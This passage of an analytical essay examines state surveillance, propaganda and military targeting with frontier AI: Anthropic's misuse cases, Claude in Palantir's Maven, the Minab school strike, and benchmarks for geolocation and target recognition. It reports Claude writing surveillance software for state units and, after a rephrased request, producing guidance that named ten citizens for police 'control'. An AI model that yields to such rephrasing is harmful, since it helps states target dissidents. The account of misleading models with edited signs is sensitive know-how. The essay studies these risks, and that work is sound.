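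Microsoft closed its investigation in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the law firm's findings matched those of the previous September. The article also reports that Microsoft promised a new anonymous channel for reporting concerns and stricter reviews before it signs deals with security agencies. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* repeats that customers may not use its services for mass surveillance of civilians and must keep humans overseeing the AI. The new reviews may stop some contracts, but they would not let Microsoft check what a customer does after signing.

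### Surveillance with Claude

Anthropic reviews some of its users' activity and has discovered several state surveillance projects that way. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected them as its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such use is, and nobody outside the company has checked most of the details. The cases do show two kinds of help that states get from a hosted model, and a ban affects the two very differently.

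A single subscriber in Mali used Claude to write software for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors around 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic believes he was a consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and produces a dossier on any phone number. The component that writes dossiers stopped requiring a warrant at the subscriber's request.

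A language model running on the intelligence service's own premises produces the dossiers, so the intercepted calls never have to pass through Claude. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledges that this did not affect the platform. The service lost Claude's help with fixing and extending the platform, although it could presumably use another coding model instead. A local model was apparently good enough for the analysis, and Claude was mainly valuable for the programming.

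In a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria, the operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels without Claude, then used it to turn them into structured records in Chinese. These included profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude then drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies during the conversations. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

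The operator spoke no Arabic and could not check Claude's work, so had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and review its own messages for dialect, military terms and the target's psychology. A second pass can catch slips, but a model that misunderstands a Syrian idiom when writing may well misunderstand it again when reviewing. Anthropic calls the outreach credible but does not say whether anyone agreed to work for the operator. A ban interrupts this kind of operation mid-conversation, at least until the operator finds another translator.

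Much of the other Chinese work was clerical. One contractor had Claude score news articles and social media posts for political sensitivity and rewrite them as government briefings. The pipeline handled between 15 and a little over 30 articles a day, which one person could read in a morning, so Claude made the work easier more than it increased the volume. Anthropic also describes a religious affairs unit that once needed many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. That would be a much larger gain, but the case study gives no earlier staffing figures.

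Two Iranian units used Claude both to build surveillance tools and to analyse data. Claude built them a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while collecting the identities of social media users, and a web front end for a shared system of surveillance files called Arman. It also analysed 155,216 tweets, from which one of the units picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Closing the units' 16 Claude accounts stopped further analysis, but the units still have the extension.

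Claude declined the Iranians' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but wrote much of their surveillance software, because a request for a browser extension or a database screen looks much like ordinary web development, especially when the user splits it into small pieces. Requests for analysis are easier to recognise because the names and the purpose are usually in the prompt. Even so, Claude at first refused to write one report for Chinese police work against unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control".

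Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). His claim about targets fits the cases in Anthropic's report, which mostly involve dissidents and minorities that these governments have long pursued. It fits Unit 8200 less well, since the unit went from storing the communications of tens of thousands of suspects to storing those of millions of people.

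### Propaganda in other languages

State propagandists use the same translation ability to put their own material into languages their staff do not write well. Three Iranian institutions used Claude to turn official intelligence bulletins into tailored content in six languages, and planned to expand to 20. People working with Russian state media had it write Russian articles from Romanian and Moldovan sources, Latin American Spanish articles from Telegram posts, and captions and scripts for live television. An operator whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. The operator also drafted testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses, though Anthropic could not confirm that they did.

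A ban does little about text that is already published, and it leaves the propagandists with their outlets, which for Russia include Sputnik and RT. Anthropic says most of the influence operations it caught attracted little or no genuine engagement. The Russian media workers had an advantage over the others because their employers already had an audience, but the Telegram post that Anthropic could match to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

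## Intelligence analysis and target selection in the Maven Smart System

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers compared translated phone calls with targeting systems that the army kept separately. The US military does this kind of matching in the Maven Smart System, which puts images, radar tracks, intercepts and written reports on one map and lets a commander order a strike from the same screen. Maven includes a language model, which was Claude until some point in 2026. This is probably the best-known military use of a frontier model, but it is hard to judge because the model is a small part of a platform that took years to build.

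### From sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video, which US forces were collecting much faster than analysts could watch it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, an American company that specialises in combining data, took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives an unusually full account of the result, based on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

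The process starts with data feeds. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, had 179 of them in 2024 and has more now. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents arrive in incompatible formats, so engineers must convert them before anyone can view them together. Analysts used to compare the outputs of separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

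Computer-vision models, which are trained to find objects in images, then search the video and satellite pictures. Each possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, and a person confirms or corrects the label. The detection appears on a shared map with all the other data, including the positions of friendly forces.

When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

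No step in this sequence needs a language model. Vision models find the vehicles, ordinary software can rank aircraft by distance and fuel, and the map displays information from a database.

### Where the language model comes in

Claude reached Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), software that connects language models to the company's other products. Its most obvious use is to let people ask questions in plain language. If an analyst asks which missile launchers near a certain port have moved since yesterday, the language model turns the question into a search, Maven runs it and returns the matching detections, and the language model writes the answer. The language model doesn't have to process any video because the vision models have already done so.

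Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. Palantir has demonstrated similar uses, but its best-known demonstration, from 2023, used an invented scenario to show features the company was still planning.

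Other uses look more like office work. CSIS describes one tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, another for building assistants that have access to an organisation's own information, and a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report from 5 October 2026.

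Accounts of the Iran war describe the model as more directly involved in choosing targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have Maven with Claude list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. It also cites a Guardian report that the system recommends weapons based on stock levels and past performance and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

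These accounts describe the whole platform and mostly don't distinguish Claude's contribution. The coordinates presumably came from sensors and target databases, since a language model can't locate a launcher without them. Claude more likely sorted the candidate targets and wrote the accompanying text.

The Pentagon could use Claude this way only because Claude ran on its classified networks. Palantir announced the arrangement in November 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to have a model on those networks. An ordinary Claude subscriber had a similar model but could have learned nothing about Iranian launchers from it, because the detections were in Maven.

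Anthropic's contract, which covered more than Maven, was worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Both figures are upper limits and actual spending may differ, so they give only a rough idea of the proportions. Palantir also keeps people, some of them former senior military officials, inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software working, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

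James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, called secure computing power one of the department's biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it is asking Congress to pay for government-owned ones and for containers of servers that can go to units in the field.

### The Iran war figures

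The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). By 8 April, the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not show how it reached that figure.

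Judging by the three totals, the pace of strikes fell quickly. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, another 1,000 or so over the next three days, and then roughly 320 a day for the rest of the period. They had Maven throughout, so something else must explain why the first day was three times as busy as the others. Most likely, planners had prepared the opening list before the war and had gathered the aircraft and missiles to attack it. The number of targets struck therefore depends on the supply of weapons and the state of old intelligence files as well as the speed of the software.

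One estimate separates the language models' effect on speed from that of the rest of Maven. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now 50 times as fast as before. The official did not say how the gains were measured, and it is unclear from the public account which part of the work became faster. The official was also not a neutral judge, because the agency produced Maven's computer-vision models.

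"Targeting" can mean the whole process or one task within it, and the difference matters a great deal when estimating how much a language model speeds it up. Suppose a target takes ten hours to prepare, with four spent on reading and writing and six on checking images, legal review and approval. A language model that makes the reading and writing five times as fast cuts those four hours to 48 minutes, but the target still takes 6.8 hours, so the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast. The whole process could become five times as fast only if the model also sped up the checks or people skipped some of them.

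In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff, according to a Georgetown University study. The comparison doesn't isolate Maven's effect, because an exercise is easier than a war in many ways and computing and communications had otherwise improved over those 20 years. It also provides almost no evidence about Claude, because Palantir did not announce until November 2024 that it was bringing the model to classified networks. If anything, the result suggests that most of the reduction in staff came before the frontier model arrived.

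Officials also say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. Language models are clearly useful for processing text, as they are for translating intercepts, but the figure doesn't show how much of the text goes through a language model, how accurate the results are, or how much of the output anyone uses.

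The Pentagon could measure the language model's contribution fairly easily in an exercise by comparing two targeting cells, one with the model and one without, but no such comparison is public. Both cells would get the same feeds and targets, and the Pentagon would measure each cell's speed and errors.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a military facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. By 2018, the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

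An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Commercial images from 2018 already showed it, so the officials' images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough.

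Central Command fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff relied on its AI too much. These staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

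Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. In a narrow sense this may well be right, because software that copies a wrong database entry onto a list is working as designed. After the strike, however, Palantir added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The check that staff had imagined was therefore possible to build, though nobody had built it before the strike.

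The public findings concern Maven as a whole and do not establish whether or how Claude contributed to the error. Language models are good at comparing an old database entry with a later note that contradicts it. But Claude could have done this at Minab only if someone had connected it to the system that held the analyst's note. Central Command had connected Maven to well over a hundred data feeds, but apparently not to that system.

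The investigators also found causes outside the software. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. At an hour per target, reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken Central Command's one remaining person about six months, and the old team of ten two and a half weeks. Reviewers who map the civilians around a target seem likely to notice a school, although Bloomberg's sources do not claim that a review would certainly have caught the mistake.

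Klare recounts that officials initially told the New York Times that the mistake was a human error and unlikely to be the result of new technology. The later finding of over-reliance on AI doesn't necessarily contradict this, since trusting software to make a check it doesn't make is also a human error. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which the mission considers a war crime.

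The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Advisers to Hegseth plan to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. Until it is published, the account of what Maven did rests largely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame or protect the software.

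### Human approval

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift data so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The known facts about Minab are consistent with both statements. The site went through the usual stages of review, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

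Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike but question how meaningful that approval is. In Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign asks how thoroughly people check each target on a long list that software produced. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford calls human reviews of machine decisions "essentially perfunctory". Others warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it.

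The Minab strike partly supports the critics. Several people could have stopped it, and some apparently assumed that Maven had done a check for them. But the wrong entry was in the database long before anyone loaded it into Maven, and a slower process that relied on the same entry might have hit the school too, because staff who compile a target list by hand do not necessarily question what is on it. The stronger objection to Maven's speed is that the military used the time saved to strike more targets sooner, when it could have used some of that time to look at recent images of each target.

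### Replacing Claude

On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the department and the company failed to agree on contract terms. The order became an unplanned test of how easily a large customer can replace one hosted model with another.

AIP sits between the model and the rest of Maven, and Palantir says it works with models from any company. In principle, engineers could switch models by sending the same requests to a different one, without changing the rest of the system.

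Many of Maven's prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. A prompt that makes one model return a bare list of targets may make another add a sentence of explanation, which can break the program that reads the list. Engineers have to retest each workflow to find such problems. They also have to install the new model on classified networks, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said takes a lot of work.

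Some users did not want to replace Claude. A Pentagon technologist quoted by Air Force Times said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still creating workflows with Claude. Users told the trade publication Capacity that the work might take a year and a half (*Replacing Claude could take 18 months*). Before the order, a senior administration official had told Axios that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government uses, which would make an abrupt switch harder.

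By 20 March the Marine Corps had said in an interview that it would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. On 8 June the rest of the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

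Accounts conflict on whether the department then stopped using Claude. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven.

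The public evidence does not settle which account is correct, and both could be partly right. Palantir may have changed Maven's default model while some commands kept older workflows running on Claude. The BBC's wording also does not make clear whether the use in the final week went through Maven or another system. Because Anthropic was suing the department, Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the change as quick and painless. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing an arrangement that had already ended.

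If Michael is right, the Maven change probably took three to six months, and if the BBC's sources are right, it took about seven. Both estimates are much shorter than the 18 months users had feared, but much longer than switching suppliers would take if hosted models were fully interchangeable.

There is less evidence on the quality of the substitutes. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He did not name the users or describe any test. A former senior defense official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Both accounts may be accurate, because the models improved in the months between them, and a new version of ChatGPT could easily look better than the last version of Claude the department had approved.

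A replacement for Claude that is just as good on average still makes different mistakes. Scientific American points out that people who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need checking. After the switch, they may keep looking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defense official, told the magazine she worries about a slightly higher risk of automation bias in the early stages. This risk should fade as users gain experience, but the department was taking it during a war.

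The Pentagon expanded Maven throughout the dispute over its model. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the defence budget. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper, and a licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps.

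## Satellite images, photographs and target recognition

In Maven, Claude worked on detections that other models had already made. But Claude, GPT and Gemini are vision-language models, which can also analyze images directly, so anyone with an account can upload a picture and ask about it. They are often good at working out where an ordinary photograph was taken, but less dependable with satellite images of military sites. They are poorly suited to following a tank in live drone video, which is better done by small models that an army has trained on its own footage.

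### Locating a photograph

A soldier who posts a photograph online may reveal where it was taken. Analysts work out the location by comparing road markings, buildings, plants and signs with what they know of different countries, a practice called geolocation.

The closest comparison with human experts comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and guess where it is. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) gave 500 such scenes to nine models and recruited three top players, including the reigning world champion. The players named the right country in 90 to 97 percent of scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 91 percent and GPT-5 in 88 percent. The players' percentages appear to be based on only 150 of the scenes, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a difference in skill. Most intelligence analysts are presumably worse at this than a world champion,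 so a model would help them more.

Street View scenes are easier to locate than a soldier's photograph in one respect, because players also use clues such as the camera car and the image quality. Identifying the country is also rarely precise enough for an army. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using images from videos in which people solve location puzzles step by step. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 66 percent of the images from YouTube, which mostly show Europe and America, to within a kilometre, compared with 6 percent of those from the Chinese site Bilibili, which mostly show China.

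Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to regional bias in the models. That is plausible, but 6 percent seems to be three images out of 47, and the puzzles on Bilibili may be harder. Gemini still came within 200 kilometres for 55 percent of the Chinese images, so it often located the general area. An army that wants to use a model in the Sahel or eastern Ukraine should first test it on photographs from there.

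Hosted models did much better than open-weight ones in both tests. The four small open-weight models in GeoRC named the right country in 58 to 69 percent of scenes, and the best open-weight model that Qian and colleagues tested located 19 percent of the YouTube images to within a kilometre. All of these models are now fairly old, so the gap may have changed.

Newer hosted models are not always better at identifying where a photograph was taken. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints a small 2025 trial by the investigative group Bellingcat, which used 20 of its own holiday photographs. Google's AI Mode came first, and was the only model to recognise the Dutch resort of Noordwijk from a beach with a hotel and a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had come first in Bellingcat's initial trial two months earlier. By then OpenAI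 had removed o4-mini-high from its chatbot's menu in a routine product update, so Bellingcat had lost its best OpenAI tool for the job.

### False signs and confident answers

Models rely heavily on any writing in a picture, which makes them easy to mislead. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change the signs in 5,111 scenes and showed the edited images to 20 models. When the new text named a place on another continent, the median location error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Where the false name could be found on a map, between 6.5 and 20.1 percent of answers, depending on the model, fell within 50 kilometres of the place it named.

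Warning the model worked poorly in a smaller trial with two models. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text fitted the scene, it detected 14 percent of the conflicts, and an explicit warning raised this to 49 percent. The same warning lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 33 to 19 percent. The main test may exaggerate the problem, because the models had to give coordinates immediately, with no room to reason. Even so, anyone who can edit a photograph before posting it can try to mislead an intelligence service this way.

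An analyst can also mislead a model by mentioning a hunch, which the model may then repeat as a finding. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five models city photographs with a true but vague hint, such as "I took this photo near" a landmark up to six kilometres away. When the picture contained few clues, the typical error was exactly the distance between the landmark and the true location, so the models were mostly repeating the hint.

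Zhang and Wang also asked the models whether a photograph came from within 150 metres of a claimed place. They scored the answers with *d′*, a measure of how well someone separates true claims from false ones, on which 0 is no better than guessing. No model reached a *d′* of 1, which means about 69 percent correct on an even mix of true and false claims for someone who favours neither answer. When a model accepted a false claim, it gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84 percent of cases, so an analyst could not use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

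The reasons models give for their answers are not much help either. Talreja and colleagues compared them with experts' reasons and found that the models often chose a country first and then justified it, sometimes with details that were not in the picture. When scored for similarity, the experts' explanations got 57 against each other, and the best model's got 44 against the experts'. A language model given the answer but not the picture scored 18.

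An analyst can often check a location suggested by the model by comparing the photograph with satellite or street-level images of the place. This makes geolocation one of the better uses of bare remote access. It needs only a prompt, and a few minutes' delay rarely matters. Photographs from social media are already public, although the supplier can see which ones interest the service.

### Satellite images of military sites

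*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on satellite images of military sites. Several of the researchers work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. The team collected 10,738 images from 24 countries and wrote questions about them, most with four possible answers. Some questions were about a facility's purpose or what had changed between two dates.

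Gemini 3 Flash named the main type of site, such as a port, an airfield or a launch site, in 82 percent of cases, and the finer category in 88 percent. The models were much weaker at marking where objects were in an image, and Lai and colleagues call their overall performance moderate. The multiple-choice format probably overstates their ability. The researchers left out the wrong options that were easiest to rule out, but also those most easily confused with the right answer, which an analyst looking at a real image would still have to consider.

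Open-weight models, which an army can run on its own servers, did nearly as well as hosted ones. Qwen3-VL-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came second overall, just ahead of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. A smaller Qwen model was within about a point of Gemini at naming the type of site.

It can then train the model further on its own images. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a small model trained to recognise military installations in remote areas, and reports that it beat far larger general models. The model still had trouble with camouflaged sites and with civilian buildings that resemble military ones. The paper also found that mentioning military sites in the prompt gives the model a strong hint, so an analyst should begin with an open question such as "What does this image show?"

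Radar images look unlike ordinary photographs, and a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to identify vehicles in them. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that a language-vision model identified detailed features of military vehicles with 98 percent accuracy after further training on radar images. The training and test images both came from MSTAR, a public collection, so the model might do worse on images from another radar or landscape.

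### One launcher in a thousand images

Armies want software to search satellite images because they have too many for people to view. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day's images from its satellites. Most of those images show nothing of military interest, so even software with a high accuracy score can produce more false alarms than real finds.

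Suppose 10 images out of 10,000 show a missile launcher. A model finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other images.

- Correct alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 509 = 1.9 percent

The model raises about 509 alerts, and only 9 or 10 of them are right. It is still very useful to an analyst, because checking the alerts at two minutes an image takes 17 hours, while looking at all 10,000 images would take 333. An analyst who checks only the alerts would miss, on average, one launcher in every two batches of this size, and might also dismiss a real one too quickly after rejecting fifty false alarms in a row.

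Without an analyst, the same model would be useless or dangerous. If an army attacked every place the model flagged, about 500 of its 509 targets would have no launcher. For even half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Rechecking the alerts with a second, equally accurate model would leave about 34, of which nine would be right. That assumes the two models' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because both may well mistake the same fuel lorry for a launcher.

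The problem is that launchers are rare. If half of the images showed one, 95 percent of the same model's alerts would be right. Every image in RRS-10K has some military connection, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how many false alarms a model would raise over ordinary countryside.

### Detecting vehicles in live video

Software that processes live video has to draw a box around each object many times a second. Engineers usually do this with models called detectors, which have millions of parameters, compared with the hundreds of billions a large language model may have. Many detectors are free to download, but their developers trained them mostly on civilian images.

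A group of European research institutes and arms companies tested whether such detectors were suitable for military work. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The footage included T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. Only members of the project have the footage, so no detector could have been trained on it.

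The researchers scored the detectors out of 100 on average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The best detector scored 29.3 overall and 18.7 on video from the air. Further training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best score from the air to 27.1, but made the detectors worse at ground level. For small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure. These scores are for an easy version of the task with only two labels, "person" and "vehicle", so a detector lost no points if it could not tell a tank from a family car.

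Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military footage is still crucial. Their results support this only indirectly, because the team did not train any detector on such footage and measure the improvement. Some of the low scores also came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters for detecting whether a tank is present. The team did not test hosted vision-language models, but such models had difficulty locating objects in satellite images, so they may also struggle with this task.

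Khlaaf and colleagues claim that narrow models built for a military purpose do a given task better than general ones. This is more convincing for target recognition than for summarising reports, because military vehicles are rare in public pictures and armies have good reasons not to publish their footage. An army that has filmed tanks with its own sensors in snow, rain and woodland has footage that a subscription to a frontier model does not include.

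### Recognition on board a drone

Even a hosted model that recognised every tank would be hard to use in a drone attack, because the drone would have to send it video and wait for an answer. If the answer took two seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about 56 metres in that time, and the target may have moved as well. A hundred drones each sending video at 5 megabits a second would need a combined 500 megabits a second, over radio links that the enemy is trying to jam.

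Some Ukrainian attack drones guide themselves over the last stretch because the video link the pilot uses to fly them often fails near the target, when the signal is jammed or the drone drops behind a hill or trees. While the picture is still good, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. Software on the drone then finds the vehicle in each new frame and steers towards it without the pilot. The computer has to be small and cheap, since the drone destroys itself in the attack.

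The pilot of such a drone recognises and marks the target, and the software only has to track it. A high hit rate would therefore not necessarily mean that the software is good at recognising targets. If jamming defeated half of all manual attacks in the last few seconds, a simple tracker that cannot tell a tank from a tractor could double the number of hits.

A drone that searches for its own targets has to be able to recognize them. As in the search for launchers, most of the thousands of frames it examines contain no target, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Once the drone loses its link, no analyst can reject them.

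### Labels and code from a hosted model

A hosted model could still help an army build the detector that runs on the drone. It could help label the thousands of training images that the detector needs and help write the software.

Lai and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a hosted model, to help with labelling when they built a test. Experts described each kind of target, and the model drafted questions and answers from those descriptions and from published sources such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*. It also wrote short descriptions of objects in the images, which two specialised models, Grounding DINO and SAM 3, used to draw boxes and outlines around the objects. People then reviewed and corrected the results. An army could produce training data for a detector in the same way.

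Their images came from public and commercial sources such as Google Earth and Maxar, so uploading them revealed little. Uploading footage from an army's own sensors would reveal more, so the army may have to label it with a model on its own network. The draft labels are also least reliable for rare or camouflaged equipment, where the detector most needs good examples, so experts still have to check those by hand.

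Hosted models might also generate images. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a proposal to use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield. Liezenga and colleagues also recommend artificial images, but as a supplement to real footage, which they urge armies to collect.

There is less evidence on code. Claude Code reportedly helped with Maven's prompts and workflows, but CSIS found no public confirmation that coding agents write Maven's underlying software. Code is probably not the main obstacle, because an engineer can download a good detector in minutes. A coding agent could save time in adapting the detector to a particular camera and onboard computer. If the supplier later closed the army's account, the army would keep the finished detector and the labels.

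## Planning for drones and robots

A language model hosted in a data centre responds too slowly to steer a drone in the last seconds of an attack, but many decisions about a flight are less urgent. Before takeoff, the model can help operators choose where the drone should go, what it should look for and in what order, provided that software on the drone handles the faster decisions.

### Four layers of control

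Engineers usually split the control of a robot into layers, each of which takes its goal from the layer above and works faster than it. For a drone, they look roughly like this:

| Layer | Example | How often it decides | Can a hosted model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Search the harbour with four drones | Every few minutes or hours | Yes |
| Steps | Fly to the pier, look for a boat, report back | Every few seconds or minutes | Yes, if the drone can wait for an answer |
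| Path | Pass to the left of the crane | Several times a second | Only if the drone flies slowly or stops |
| Stability | Speed up the front rotors | Hundreds of times a second | No |

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer from a remote model. If it first detects a power line 30 metres ahead, it will hit the line before the answer arrives. A ground robot moving at one metre a second would cover only two metres in that time. A stability controller always runs on the machine itself because, at 400 cycles a second, it would have to issue 800 commands during the same wait.

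A drone can avoid much of the waiting for the model if the model writes the whole plan at once. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes how a language model can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without special training if its prompt lists the drone's commands. The drone then flies the route without querying the model again, unless something unexpected happens. Writing a free-form program is slow, so a system called TypeFly restricts the model to a very small programming language with commands such as take off, move and rotate, which cuts the time to write a plan to less than half a second.

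### The Pentagon's swarm contest

The Pentagon wants software of this kind for groups of drones, boats and ground vehicles. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in launching a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-screen orders into instructions for machines. The contest has increasingly difficult rounds, and a company that fails one is eliminated.

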